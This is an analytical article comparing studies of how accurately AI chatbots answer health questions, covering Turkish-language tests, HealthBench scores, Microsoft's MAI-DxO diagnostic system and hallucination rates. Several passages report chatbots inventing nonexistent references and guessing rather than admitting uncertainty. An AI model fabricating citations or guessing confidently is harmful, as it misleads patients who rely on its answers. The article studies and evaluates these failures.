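*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) evaluated more recent models' answers about an injury to the cartilage and ligaments of the wrist. Four chatbots gave 11 answers each. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four faulty answers each, while ChatGPT 5.5 and the search-based chatbot Perplexity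 gave none. This is encouraging, though 11 answers without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

A larger study from August 2026 had less reassuring results. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* collected 290 answers from five chatbots to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets. The information was broadly useful, but every chatbot produced some potentially harmful content. According to the paper, the main difficulty for chatbots is recognizing when an ordinary diet question raises clinical safety concerns, as it may for vulnerable groups or particular nutrients.

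### Why the failure rates differ

| Study | Questions and how they were chosen | Models and date | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kılınç | 10, origin unknown | Five unnamed models, date unknown | Not "correct and effective" | 70% |
| Tiller and colleagues | 50, designed to push chatbots towards misinformation | Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2, ChatGPT (version uncertain); February 2025 | Could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm | 49.6% |
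| Draelos and colleagues | 222 requests for advice, from common searches | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 (a few answers from 3.0); September–December 2024 | Worse than a board-certified physician's written answer | 21.6–43.2% |
| Blasingame and colleagues | 45 clinical questions, written by chatbots | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Copilot, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3; January–April 2025 | Some disagreement with the librarians, or anything short of a full match | 12% or 79% |
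| Yesil | "Everyday" questions, number not given | GPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama3-8b; test date not given | Inaccurate, by an unstated standard | About 24% |
| *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* | 11, all on one wrist injury | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity; published November 2026 | At least one inaccurate or misleading statement | 18.2% |

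The standard for failure probably affects the failure rate most. In the librarians' study, the same answers have a failure rate of 12% or 79%, depending on the standard. In the *BMJ Open* study, counting only highly problematic answers would cut the rate from 49.6% to 19.6%. "Correct and effective" could describe almost any standard in this range, from lenient to strict.

The choice of questions also affects the failure rate, as the two largest English-language tests in the table suggest. Tiller and colleagues found a failure rate of 59% on open questions, while Draelos and colleagues found 31%, even though the latter's standard was in some ways stricter. The age of the models can't easily explain the gap, since the *BMJ Open* study used newer versions of Gemini and Llama. That study's adversarial wording and its choice of subjects prone to misinformation are more likely causes.

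The amount of patient information a chatbot receives can have an even larger effect. The Inquirer's article describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* that gave 21 models 29 patient cases in stages. According to Eickhoff, the models failed to suggest the right set of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time when they had only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. With examination findings and laboratory results, their accuracy rose above 90%. A short question from the public is usually closer to the first situation.

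The failure rate rises again on harder tasks. *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* (2026) had chatbots plan intravenous feeding for critically ill adults, a task no patient would attempt, and compared the results with pharmacists' plans. Only about 10% of the chatbots' plans were acceptable without changes, a failure rate of about 90%, and nearly 25% raised a critical concern.

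How much newer models have improved is harder to judge, because none of the results in the table separates older from newer versions of the same chatbot. Yesil, for instance, gives one average for four models that include both ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Which version a study tested can also be uncertain. Hedrih lists the ChatGPT model in the *BMJ Open* study as 3.5, available from November 2022, but Blasingame and colleagues used the free ChatGPT in the same part of 2025 and recorded it as GPT-4o. The 3.5 label may refer to the model with which ChatGPT was launched. Companies have also worked on health answers since those tests. The Inquirer reports that Meta used training data selected with the help of more than 1,000 physicians for a model released in April 2026, and that OpenAI was working with more than 250.

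### Whether one chatbot is more reliable than another

Some comparisons have found fairly clear differences between models, although Kılınç thought there were too few data to say which is more reliable. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, Claude and Gemini each gave significantly fewer problematic answers than Llama, and Claude gave significantly fewer unsafe answers than either Llama or GPT-4o.

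The other differences in problematic answers were not statistically significant, but the analysis was probably too conservative. It treated the chatbots' results as independent samples, although all four had answered the same questions. A paired test, which compares the chatbots question by question, is less affected by noise. Given the correlations in the paper, it would probably have shown a significant difference between GPT-4o and both Claude and Llama.

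The studies don't rank the chatbots consistently. *Comparative analysis of ChatGPT and Gemini (Bard) in medical inquiry* (2025), a review of tests of older models, put average accuracy at 87% for ChatGPT and 71% for Gemini. In the *BMJ Open* study, Gemini had the most non-problematic answers of the five chatbots. It also had the most full matches with the librarians, 13 of 45 against 7 for Grok, though chance could easily explain the differences among the five. In the wrist study, Gemini had four faulty answers and ChatGPT had none. If the two were equally prone to error, all four errors would come from the same chatbot about one time in eight, so this reversal may also be due to chance.

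Most of these tests are too small to rank the chatbots reliably. In the *BMJ Open* study, which asked each chatbot 50 questions, Grok failed on 58% and Meta AI on 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a study with separate samples would need about 600 questions per chatbot. A paired design would need fewer, but still hundreds.

The answer also depends on what "reliable" means. In the study of vegetarian and vegan diets, the chatbots differed significantly in accuracy but not in safety. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* reports a ranking by medical safety from the NOHARM study. Systems in which several models checked one another's recommendations scored up to six times higher than single models. Kılınç's remark is therefore too sweeping as a description of the research, but it is sound advice for someone choosing between current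 chatbots, because the clearest comparison is two years old and every model in it has a successor.

### The accuracy of cited sources

Several teams have also checked the references that chatbots give and found them poor, contrary to Kılınç's statement to DHA that there are no data on chatbots' sources. Tiller and colleagues asked chatbots for ten scientific references with each closed question. The median completeness score was 40%, and none of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some references had the wrong authors or broken links, and others were to papers that do not exist.

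In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) distinguished wholly false references from those with other errors, so a low accuracy score does not mean that all the other references were invented. They asked three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini for papers on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, repeated the requests on three consecutive days, and checked all 1,947 references against databases. ChatGPT-4.1 with web search did best, with 51% of its references accurate, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 41%. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, but not consistently. Depending on the version and the day, between 0% and 26% of references were wholly false.

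Many of the others described a real paper but contained a mistake, such as an added author or a wrong digit in the DOI, the code that identifies a paper online. A wrong digit can lead the reader to a different paper. The lists also changed from day to day. The guideline paper on which a topic was based appeared correctly on all three days for only 4% to 20% of topics, depending on the version.

Newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about rosacea, a common skin condition. The share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which makes its answers harder to check but is less misleading than citing made-up papers.

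Web search makes chatbots' answers easier to check. In the librarians' study, all of ChatGPT's answers contained linked references, as did 91% of Gemini's, 84% of Copilot's and 60% of Grok's. DeepSeek provided no direct links. The team has not yet examined these references in detail.

Even a page that supports a chatbot's answer may be wrong. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fake studies about it online, one of which stated that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots were describing the condition as real within weeks, according to the Inquirer's article. A reader who followed the citation would have found a source that supported the answer, and would have noticed the hoax only by reading far enough.

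## Tests in Turkish and on lung disease

DHA did not report the language or subject of Kılınç's ten questions. If they were in Turkish and about the lungs, the closest comparisons are other tests in Turkish and on lung disease, most of which had failure rates well below 70%.

### The same questions in Turkish and English

Some Turkish studies have measured the effect of language by asking models the same questions in Turkish and English. The models usually scored somewhat higher in English.

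*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in May 2026 on 60 messages like those patients send, written by two orthodontists in Istanbul. Three other orthodontists scored the answers from 1 to 5. The English answers averaged 3.92, and the Turkish answers, excluding Gemini's, averaged 3.51. For Claude and GPT-4o, scores dropped most in Turkish for empathy (0.69 points), less for accuracy (0.44) and comprehensiveness (0.32), and only 0.12 for safety. No answer in either language got a low safety score from all three graders.

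Gemini failed almost completely in Turkish because its answers were unfinished rather than false. Of its 60 Turkish replies, 48 broke off partway. One explanation in the paper is that Gemini splits Turkish words into many tokens, the pieces of text in which a model writes, and so reached the researchers' 2,000-token limit. This can't fully explain the problem, because the broken answers averaged only about 115 words. Reaching the limit would have taken about 17 tokens per word, and Turkish words in chatbot answers average about seven letters. Something else probably used up the limit or stopped the text. The researchers accessed Gemini through its programming interface, so people using the ordinary app may not have had the problem.

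*Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Arterial Blood Gas Analysis* (2026) is the paired test closest to lung medicine. A blood gas test measures oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity in the blood, and doctors use it to judge how well a patient is breathing. Emergency physicians wrote 100 questions about it and scored the answers out of 28. GPT-4o averaged 22.4 in English and 21.3 in Turkish, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 19.8 and 17.5. GPT-4o hallucinated in 4% of its English answers and 7% of its Turkish ones, and Gemini in 18% and 25%, though chance could explain differences of that size.

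Both models also made more mistakes in Turkish with a standard formula for checking how the body is coping with excess acid. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96% to 88% and Gemini's from 75% to 63%. The formula is the same in any language, but the graders also counted an answer as wrong if it left the formula out, so some of the drop may come from omissions. The total scores also call for some caution, because three of the 14 items the physicians scored were word count, character count and response time.

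In *Do Large Language Models Perform Equally Across Languages?* (2026), Yörükoğlu, Aksu and colleagues had 11 anaesthetists with advanced English rate answers to ten common questions about anaesthesia. In English, 77.8% of the ratings for ChatGPT 4.0 and 70.6% of those for DeepSeek V3 were satisfactory, but both figures were below 70% in Turkish. Despite the lower Turkish ratings, the team found no unsafe or inaccurate recommendations in either language.

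The graders in that study hardly agreed with one another. The intraclass correlation for a single grader was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement. The graders also always saw the English answer before the Turkish one. In every paired test, graders know which language an answer is in, and a doctor who finds the Turkish stilted may mark it down for accuracy too.

Other paired tests disagree about which chatbots do worse in Turkish:

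- Erdem, Canbak and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-based, but not error-free*, compared answers to 14 questions about gallstones with clinical guidelines. ChatGPT did better in English. Turkish answers more often explained too little, while English ones more often exaggerated risks.
- Tığlı, Baykuş and colleagues (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Speaks For The Obstetrician*, found the opposite for ChatGPT on 14 questions about pregnancy. Its accuracy was similar in both languages, while Gemini and DeepSeek were more accurate in English.
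- Buğra (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted patient education in cardiovascular surgery practice*, had 12 heart surgeons rate ChatGPT-4's answers, 26 in each language. They found the two sets equally accurate, with an overall average of 6.4 out of 7.
- Şahin found that all three models scored higher in English on the root-canal exam questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

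Buğra also reported that the Turkish answers were far easier to read, scoring 77.7 on a readability scale against 30.2 for the English ones. But the scores come from different formulas, because Turkish words are longer and build up meaning through suffixes. Turkish answers were less readable than Buğra's in *A Study on Accuracy and Readability of Frequently Asked Questions* (Bozkurt Oflaz, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), which tested five chatbots on corneal transplants. The chatbots' Turkish answers averaged between 44 and 58, or difficult to medium, on the Ateşman index, a Turkish formula based on the length of words and sentences. Their English answers scored 38 to 45 on the comparable English scale.

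In the same study, the Turkish answers had 22% to 24% fewer words than the English ones but nearly the same number of letters, so a lower word count in Turkish does not necessarily mean that an answer is less complete.

### How language can change an answer

The orthodontic study and Yörükoğlu and colleagues both suggest that models do worse in Turkish because they learned medicine mostly from English text. Yörükoğlu and colleagues add that a model may in effect reword English material in Turkish, making it less clear. This is plausible, but neither team could examine the training data.

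One effect may be that answers lose details. In *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put 426 health questions, 36 of them on respiratory diseases, to four models in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. GPT-4o then split each answer into parts and compared them with the English version. The core of the answer was inconsistent with the English in 15% to 38% of cases, depending on the model and language. The range was 38% to 78% for references to guidelines and evidence, and 60% to 86% for caveats about individual patients.

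Turkish answers often had no guidelines, caveats or advice to see a professional. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it can't show which version was better. Still, a grader might call a Turkish answer correct but not "effective" if its main points were sound and it didn't advise seeing a doctor.

Translation can also change the question. Schlicht and colleagues produced their Turkish questions with Google Translate, and native speakers who checked 50 of them found 84% satisfactory. The speakers' suggestions included replacing medical terms with everyday words and "pig meat" with *sucuk*, a Turkish sausage. Real users also vary in how they write. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* includes a test with 80 Turkish queries containing abbreviations, spelling mistakes, colloquial phrases or a mixture of Turkish and English. The paired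 tests mostly used tidy questions written or checked by clinicians, so they may miss problems caused by this variation.

The right answer to a medical question sometimes depends on the country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes two sets of test questions translated from a Spanish medical exam into other languages. Their creators kept the Spanish doctors' answers as the key without asking doctors elsewhere whether they agreed, so a model that adapted its answer to local practice could lose marks.

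In *Assessing AI-generated smoking cessation advice for patient education in primary care*, Tuz, Merder and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI programs in Turkish whether a smoker should use medication to quit. None mentioned the drug cytisine, although the World Health Organization recommends it for quitting smoking and Turkey's national health insurance provides it free. The team suggests this is because the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved the drug. If so, the programs gave a Turkish patient an answer better suited to an American one, even though the prompt began by saying that the user lived in Turkey.

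### Turkey's medical specialty examination

Models do very well on medical exam questions from Turkey. The Medical Specialty Examination (TUS in Turkish) decides which doctors get places in specialist training. It has 240 five-option multiple-choice questions, half on basic sciences and half on clinical medicine.

In April 2024, Koçak, Oğuz and Akçalı gave four models the first exam of 2021, in Turkish, for *The role of artificial intelligence in medical education* (2025). ChatGPT 4 answered 88.75% correctly, Llama 3 70B 79.17%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 78.13% and Command R+ 50%. The human candidates averaged about 48%, but this comparison slightly favors the models because candidates left many difficult questions blank. The best human score on each half of the exam was still slightly higher than ChatGPT's.

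Newer models make very few mistakes on medical genetics questions. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* (Basdemirci and Tassoker, 2026) tested them on 233 questions from exams held between 2011 and 2025. GPT-5.1 got 97.9% right, Claude Opus 4.5 96.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.1%. Past papers are public and could have been in the models' training data, so Basdemirci, a geneticist, wrote 40 new questions. The scores hardly changed (100% for GPT-5.1, 97.5% for Claude and 95% for Gemini), so memorised answers can't account for much of the result.

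These scores make it unlikely that poor medical Turkish or a lack of basic medical knowledge would cause a recent model to fail 70% of health questions. They are much weaker evidence of how well it answers patients, because neither team checked whether the models' explanations were true. Exam questions also give the relevant facts in a doctor's words, whereas a patient may leave out the most important symptom.

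Basdemirci and Tassoker cite research in which GPT-4 identified about 90% of genetic diseases from textbook-style descriptions, but only about 20% from real people's descriptions of their own symptoms and medical histories.

### Smoking, lung cancer and other lung conditions

The smoking study by Tuz and colleagues is probably the best match for Kılınç's likely language and speciality. In April and May 2025, the team asked ten free AI programs 24 open-ended questions in Turkish. The questions came from a medical reference work, the Turkish health ministry's information site and the researchers' own practice, and five smokers checked whether anything was missing. The topics included weight gain after quitting smoking and whether e-cigarettes are less harmful than ordinary cigarettes.

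Two family physicians graded every answer on a five-step scale: incorrect, partially correct, correct, correct with a statistic or a citation, and correct with both. They judged none of the 240 answers incorrect. Average scores for the programs ran from 2.92 to 4.25, where 3 means "correct". The lowest-scoring program must therefore have given at least two answers that were only partially correct, and probably more. Scores above 3 are a weaker measure of accuracy, because the scale gives the extra points for statistics and citations.

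The physicians also used DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for judging health information, and the average score of 66 fell in its "excellent" band. That rating seems generous given the missing drug. The team also found that some programs gave general reassurance that medication was safe without discussing who should avoid it, and some described alternative therapies too favourably. A lung specialist could reasonably have failed several answers that the family physicians accepted.

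In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Large Language Models in Lung Cancer Information Delivery*, Önal and Bekce (2026) used ten common patient questions, the same number as Kılınç. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the free version of Copilot these questions in English on 23 March 2026. Two thoracic surgeons saw no clear hallucinations in the 30 answers, but gave all three chatbots middling scores of around 3 on a shortened version of DISCERN.

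The surgeons agreed perfectly on a checklist of academic standards, such as naming sources, but much less on the DISCERN scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.365. It is easy to check whether an answer names its sources, but rating its overall quality takes judgement, and deciding whether it is "effective" is closer to rating quality. The surgeons did not mark answers as right or wrong, so the study has no failure rate. Önal and Bekce cite a 2023 test of lung cancer questions by Rahsepar and colleagues, in which ChatGPT got 70.8% right and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, got 51.7%.

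Other respiratory studies are similarly mixed. *Artificial intelligence chatbots and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Şenel, Ayan and colleagues, 2026), from the chest department of Balıkesir University in western Turkey, tested four chatbots on a disease that scars the lungs. It found their answers hard to read and unclear about their sources. The answers were moderately to fairly easy to understand, but only moderately clear about what readers should do. For *Evaluating COPD care assistance*, three respiratory physicians graded chatbot answers to 40 questions in Chinese about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking. They rated most answers as good, even though two of the three chatbots were ChatGPT-3.5 and 4.0, which are now very old.

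### How the failure rates compare with 70%

| Test | Language | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kılınç | Not reported | Not "correct and effective" | 70% |
| Tuz and colleagues, smoking | Turkish | Incorrect | 0% |
| Bozkurt Oflaz and colleagues, corneal transplants | Turkish and English | Incorrect | 0% |
| The same answers | Turkish and English | Incorrect or incomplete | 20–30% |
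| Yörükoğlu and colleagues, anaesthesia | Turkish | Rating below satisfactory | Over 30% |
| The same questions | English | Rating below satisfactory | 22–29% |
| Rahsepar and colleagues, lung cancer, 2023 | English | Not fully correct | 29–48% |

Language alone is unlikely to explain the gap between these results and Kılınç's. In the blood gas study, GPT-4o scored lower in Turkish than in English by about four percent of the maximum score, and Gemini by about eight percent. A difference of that size would not raise a failure rate from 30% to 70%.

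The way Kılınç combined the models could explain much more. Bozkurt Oflaz and colleagues ran a test with almost the same design, asking five chatbots ten questions that patients often asked in their clinic and repeating each question five times. Two ophthalmologists judged 70% to 80% of each chatbot's answers correct and complete. If all five chatbots had to pass for a question to count as a success, and their failures overlapped as much as in the study by Draelos and colleagues, the success rate would have been roughly 40%. At that rate, about one in three sets of ten questions would have produced three successes or fewer.

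Harder questions could have had a similar effect. In the blood gas study, Gemini's Turkish answers averaged 20.5 out of 28 on definitions for patients but 14.2 on clinical cases for doctors. GPT-4o's averages were 23.2 and 19.5. For both models, this drop was more than twice as large as the drop in overall score from English to Turkish.

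## Benchmarks with fixed answers or scoring rubrics

The failure rates above depend heavily on what the clinicians grading free-text answers counted as good enough. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method, so its designers make most of those decisions in advance, and developers can compare each new model's score with those of earlier models. The first medical benchmarks were multiple-choice exams, which need only an answer key. Newer ones score free text with a rubric, a list of weighted points that a good answer should contain or avoid.

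### Multiple-choice examinations

A model's exam score is the share of questions on which it chose the answer in the key. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022, and Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% the following May. Leading models now score close to 100% on traditional multiple-choice tests, according to *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, an article by OnPage, which sells messaging software to hospitals. GPT-5.1's 97.9% on Turkish genetics questions fits this pattern.

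The exam format helps the models because each question supplies the relevant facts and includes the right answer among its options. A model that reasons before it answers can rule out the other options. Exams also test settled knowledge, which textbooks and revision sites repeat many times.

Scores near the top of the scale aren't very informative. On a 200-question exam, the difference between 97% and 98% is two questions, and some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the exam. In 2024, clinicians who rechecked a popular set of licensing-style questions for Google researchers judged about 7% of them unfit for testing, for reasons such as missing information or a wrong answer key. OnPage similarly argues in its article that such tests can no longer measure progress and that the field needs more realistic ones.

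### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test free-text answers on a large scale. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the research, describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

Each conversation ends with a message from a user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. Physicians have written a list of criteria for that conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A positive criterion describes something the reply should do, and a negative one something it should avoid. A second language model, the grader, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score for the conversation is:

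(points for all the criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (total of the positive points available)

The model's overall score is the average across conversations.

Suppose a 60-year-old smoker writes that they have been coughing for five weeks and asks what would help. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor soon, as a chest X-ray may be necessary | +10 |
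| Names the likely causes correctly | +5 |
| Gives sound advice on easing the cough | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Suggests taking leftover antibiotics | −8 |

A reply can earn at most 20 points. One that explains the causes well, gives sound advice on easing the cough and is easy to read, but never mentions a doctor, earns 10 points (50%), even if every sentence in it is true. If it also suggests taking leftover antibiotics, it earns only 2 points (10%). A single plain sentence telling the smoker to see a doctor about an X-ray would earn 12 points (60%), more than the long, accurate reply.

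HealthBench's rubric penalises omissions as well as errors, so its scores are probably closer to what Kılınç meant by "correct and effective" than any exam score. But a HealthBench score is an average across replies, not the percentage that were acceptable. A model could average 60% with ten replies that each score 60%, or with six perfect replies and four that score zero. If a grader passed only replies that scored at least 70%, the first model would have no passing replies and the second would have six.

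### HealthBench scores in 2025 and 2026

Early scores rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32% on the original HealthBench, and o3, released in April 2025, scored 60%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* puts less emphasis on this improvement than on how uneven the replies remained. Scores fell by a third when the test counted the worst replies instead of the average ones, and models were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Draelos and colleagues also found that models of the same generation were unreliable at asking for missing information.

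OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which LLM Reference, a site that tracks model scores, describes as focused on realistic medical-assistant responses. Its standard score includes an adjustment for length, since a long reply can pick up points simply by mentioning more things. Vellum, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, lists these length-adjusted scores:

| Model | Developer | HealthBench Professional |
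|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 56.6% |

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored only three points above OpenAI's July model, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored lower than the version before it. Progress on this test looks slower and less regular than the jump from 32% to 60%, though the two sets of scores come from different tests. LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's official score for GPT-5.6 Sol is not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's own documents, so the ranking of the four models is meaningful only if one team scored them all in the same way.

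OpenAI also reports on health in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on HealthBench, and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the October model GPT-6.1 Terra, adds one on MentalHealthBench.

The free version of ChatGPT matters more to the general public than the flagship model. In *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) reported in June that, according to OpenAI, the free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well as the company's best models on its own health tests. If so, the results that Tiller and colleagues got from free chatbots in February 2025 are a poor guide to what a free ChatGPT user would have seen by the time Kılınç spoke. We can't tell how much this affects Kılınç's own result, because the date of that test is unknown.

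### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The study that produced the "2.3 times as accurate as doctors" headlines in Turkey appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's researchers tested MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model through a diagnosis step by step. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests, considers the results and orders more if needed. Most medical AI instead takes in the symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

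The 304 cases came from Massachusetts General Hospital case conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At these conferences, an expert physician must diagnose a patient from the history and early test results. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study that used the same series, describes the cases as diagnostic puzzles with answers confirmed by pathology. The confirmed answers make the cases easy to score, but they are far from typical of the cases doctors usually see.

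Microsoft had described the method in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The system starts with a short summary of the case, and at each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result so that the system can't infer from a missing result that the test was irrelevant.

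In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the paper, describes their jobs. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would help distinguish between these diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

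*Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* (Gönen, 2026), from the newspaper *Türkiye*, reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for the physicians. With 304 cases, the Wilson interval around 83.2% runs from about 79% to 87%, so luck in the choice of cases matters much less here than with ten questions.

The physicians who scored 36.1% could use textbooks and internet searches, while physicians without such help got 22%, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news story. The physicians were general internists and primary care doctors who worked alone, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. The comparison included no specialists or whole teams, who would normally handle cases this difficult in a hospital. Reference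 material alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so consulting the right specialist would probably raise it further.

(The Turkish coverage adds some confusion. Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zekayla tıbbi teşhise ilişkin yeni araştırmanın sonuçları açıklandı* ends by stating that no real physicians took part in the comparison. They did, at least in the 2025 version, which shows individual clinicians' scores case by case. The agency may have meant that the study involved no live patients, which is true of the journal cases.)

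A second comparison used data from emergency admissions in the United States and is probably more relevant to everyday medicine. The system got 80% right and the physicians 47%, according to 박. The system did about as well as on the journal cases, but the physicians did better, so the ratio of the system's score to theirs fell from 2.3 to 1.7.

### Why a case file differs from a loose question

Ordinary models also do well in MAI-DxO's test, so Microsoft's panel of five simulated doctors explains at most part of the difference between MAI-DxO's 83% and Kılınç's 30%. In the 2025 preprint, o3 without the panel diagnosed 78.6% of cases and GPT-4o 49.3%, while generalist physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%. Сизов also reports that much of the improvement in the *Science* paper came from stronger underlying models, and that the panel added to it. The best results used GPT-5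 and GPT-5.5, which also powered ChatGPT.

The larger difference is in the information the model receives. In one of the study's cases, retold by DoNews, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

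The patient's daughter might instead ask a chatbot why her father keeps falling. She may not think to mention fruit, or an operation from years ago. The chatbot cannot look at his gums or order a blood test, and it has no Gatekeeper to answer its questions accurately from a complete file. It may also reply without asking anything. She needs to know whether he should see a doctor and how soon, and a chatbot can advise her well on that without reaching the diagnosis, but MAI-DxO gets no credit for such advice.

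Even for diagnosis, the score depends on what counts as correct. Another *Science* paper from 2026, by Brodeur and colleagues, tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 143 of the journal's cases. The right diagnosis was first on the model's list in 52% of cases and somewhere on the list in 78.3%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Counting near misses raised the figure to 97.9%. The failure rate for the same answers is therefore 48%, 22% or 2%.

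### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Kılınç complained that users can't be sure which questions AI will answer correctly. That would matter less if models declined to answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often they do. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions across six subject areas, one of which is health, and a model may decline to answer any of them.

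Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, which the firm published in November 2026, gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

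These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not mean it gets 59% of facts wrong. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and 59% of the rest incorrectly is wrong on about 12% of all questions. One that answers 60% correctly and 11% of the rest incorrectly is wrong on about 4%, but it declines to answer more than a third of the questions.

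A low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily make the answers a user receives more trustworthy either. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. But of the answers each model gave, about 44% of GPT-5's and 42% of Haiku's were right, so Haiku gave fewer wrong answers mainly because it answered fewer questions.

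The paper's index subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives no points for declining to answer. Only three leading models scored above zero when the test came out. Exams usually score a wrong answer the same as a blank, so a model gains by guessing, and a developer who wants high exam scores has little reason to discourage it.

The large spread between current models is encouraging for health questions in one respect, because it shows that frequent guessing is avoidable. It is less clear how far the rates apply to everyday questions about coughs or medicines, because those are usually much easier than the test's questions and a chatbot with web search can look up facts that the model does not know.

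### Objections to the scores

The models' training data may include the test questions. This is a serious problem with old exams and journal cases, which publishers and websites reproduce along with the answers. The best safeguard is to use new material. Basdemirci and Tassoker found that scores hardly changed on 40 newly written genetics questions. Microsoft kept 56 cases as a separate test set, and on 26 June 2025 its researchers ran MAI-DxO on a case the journal had published that day. No model could have memorised that case, but it proves little about the 304 in the study. This safeguard is weaker for GPT-5.5 than for o3, because a newer model may have been trained on more of the series. The emergency admissions are stronger evidence, since training data is much less likely to include a hospital's patient records than cases from a famous journal.

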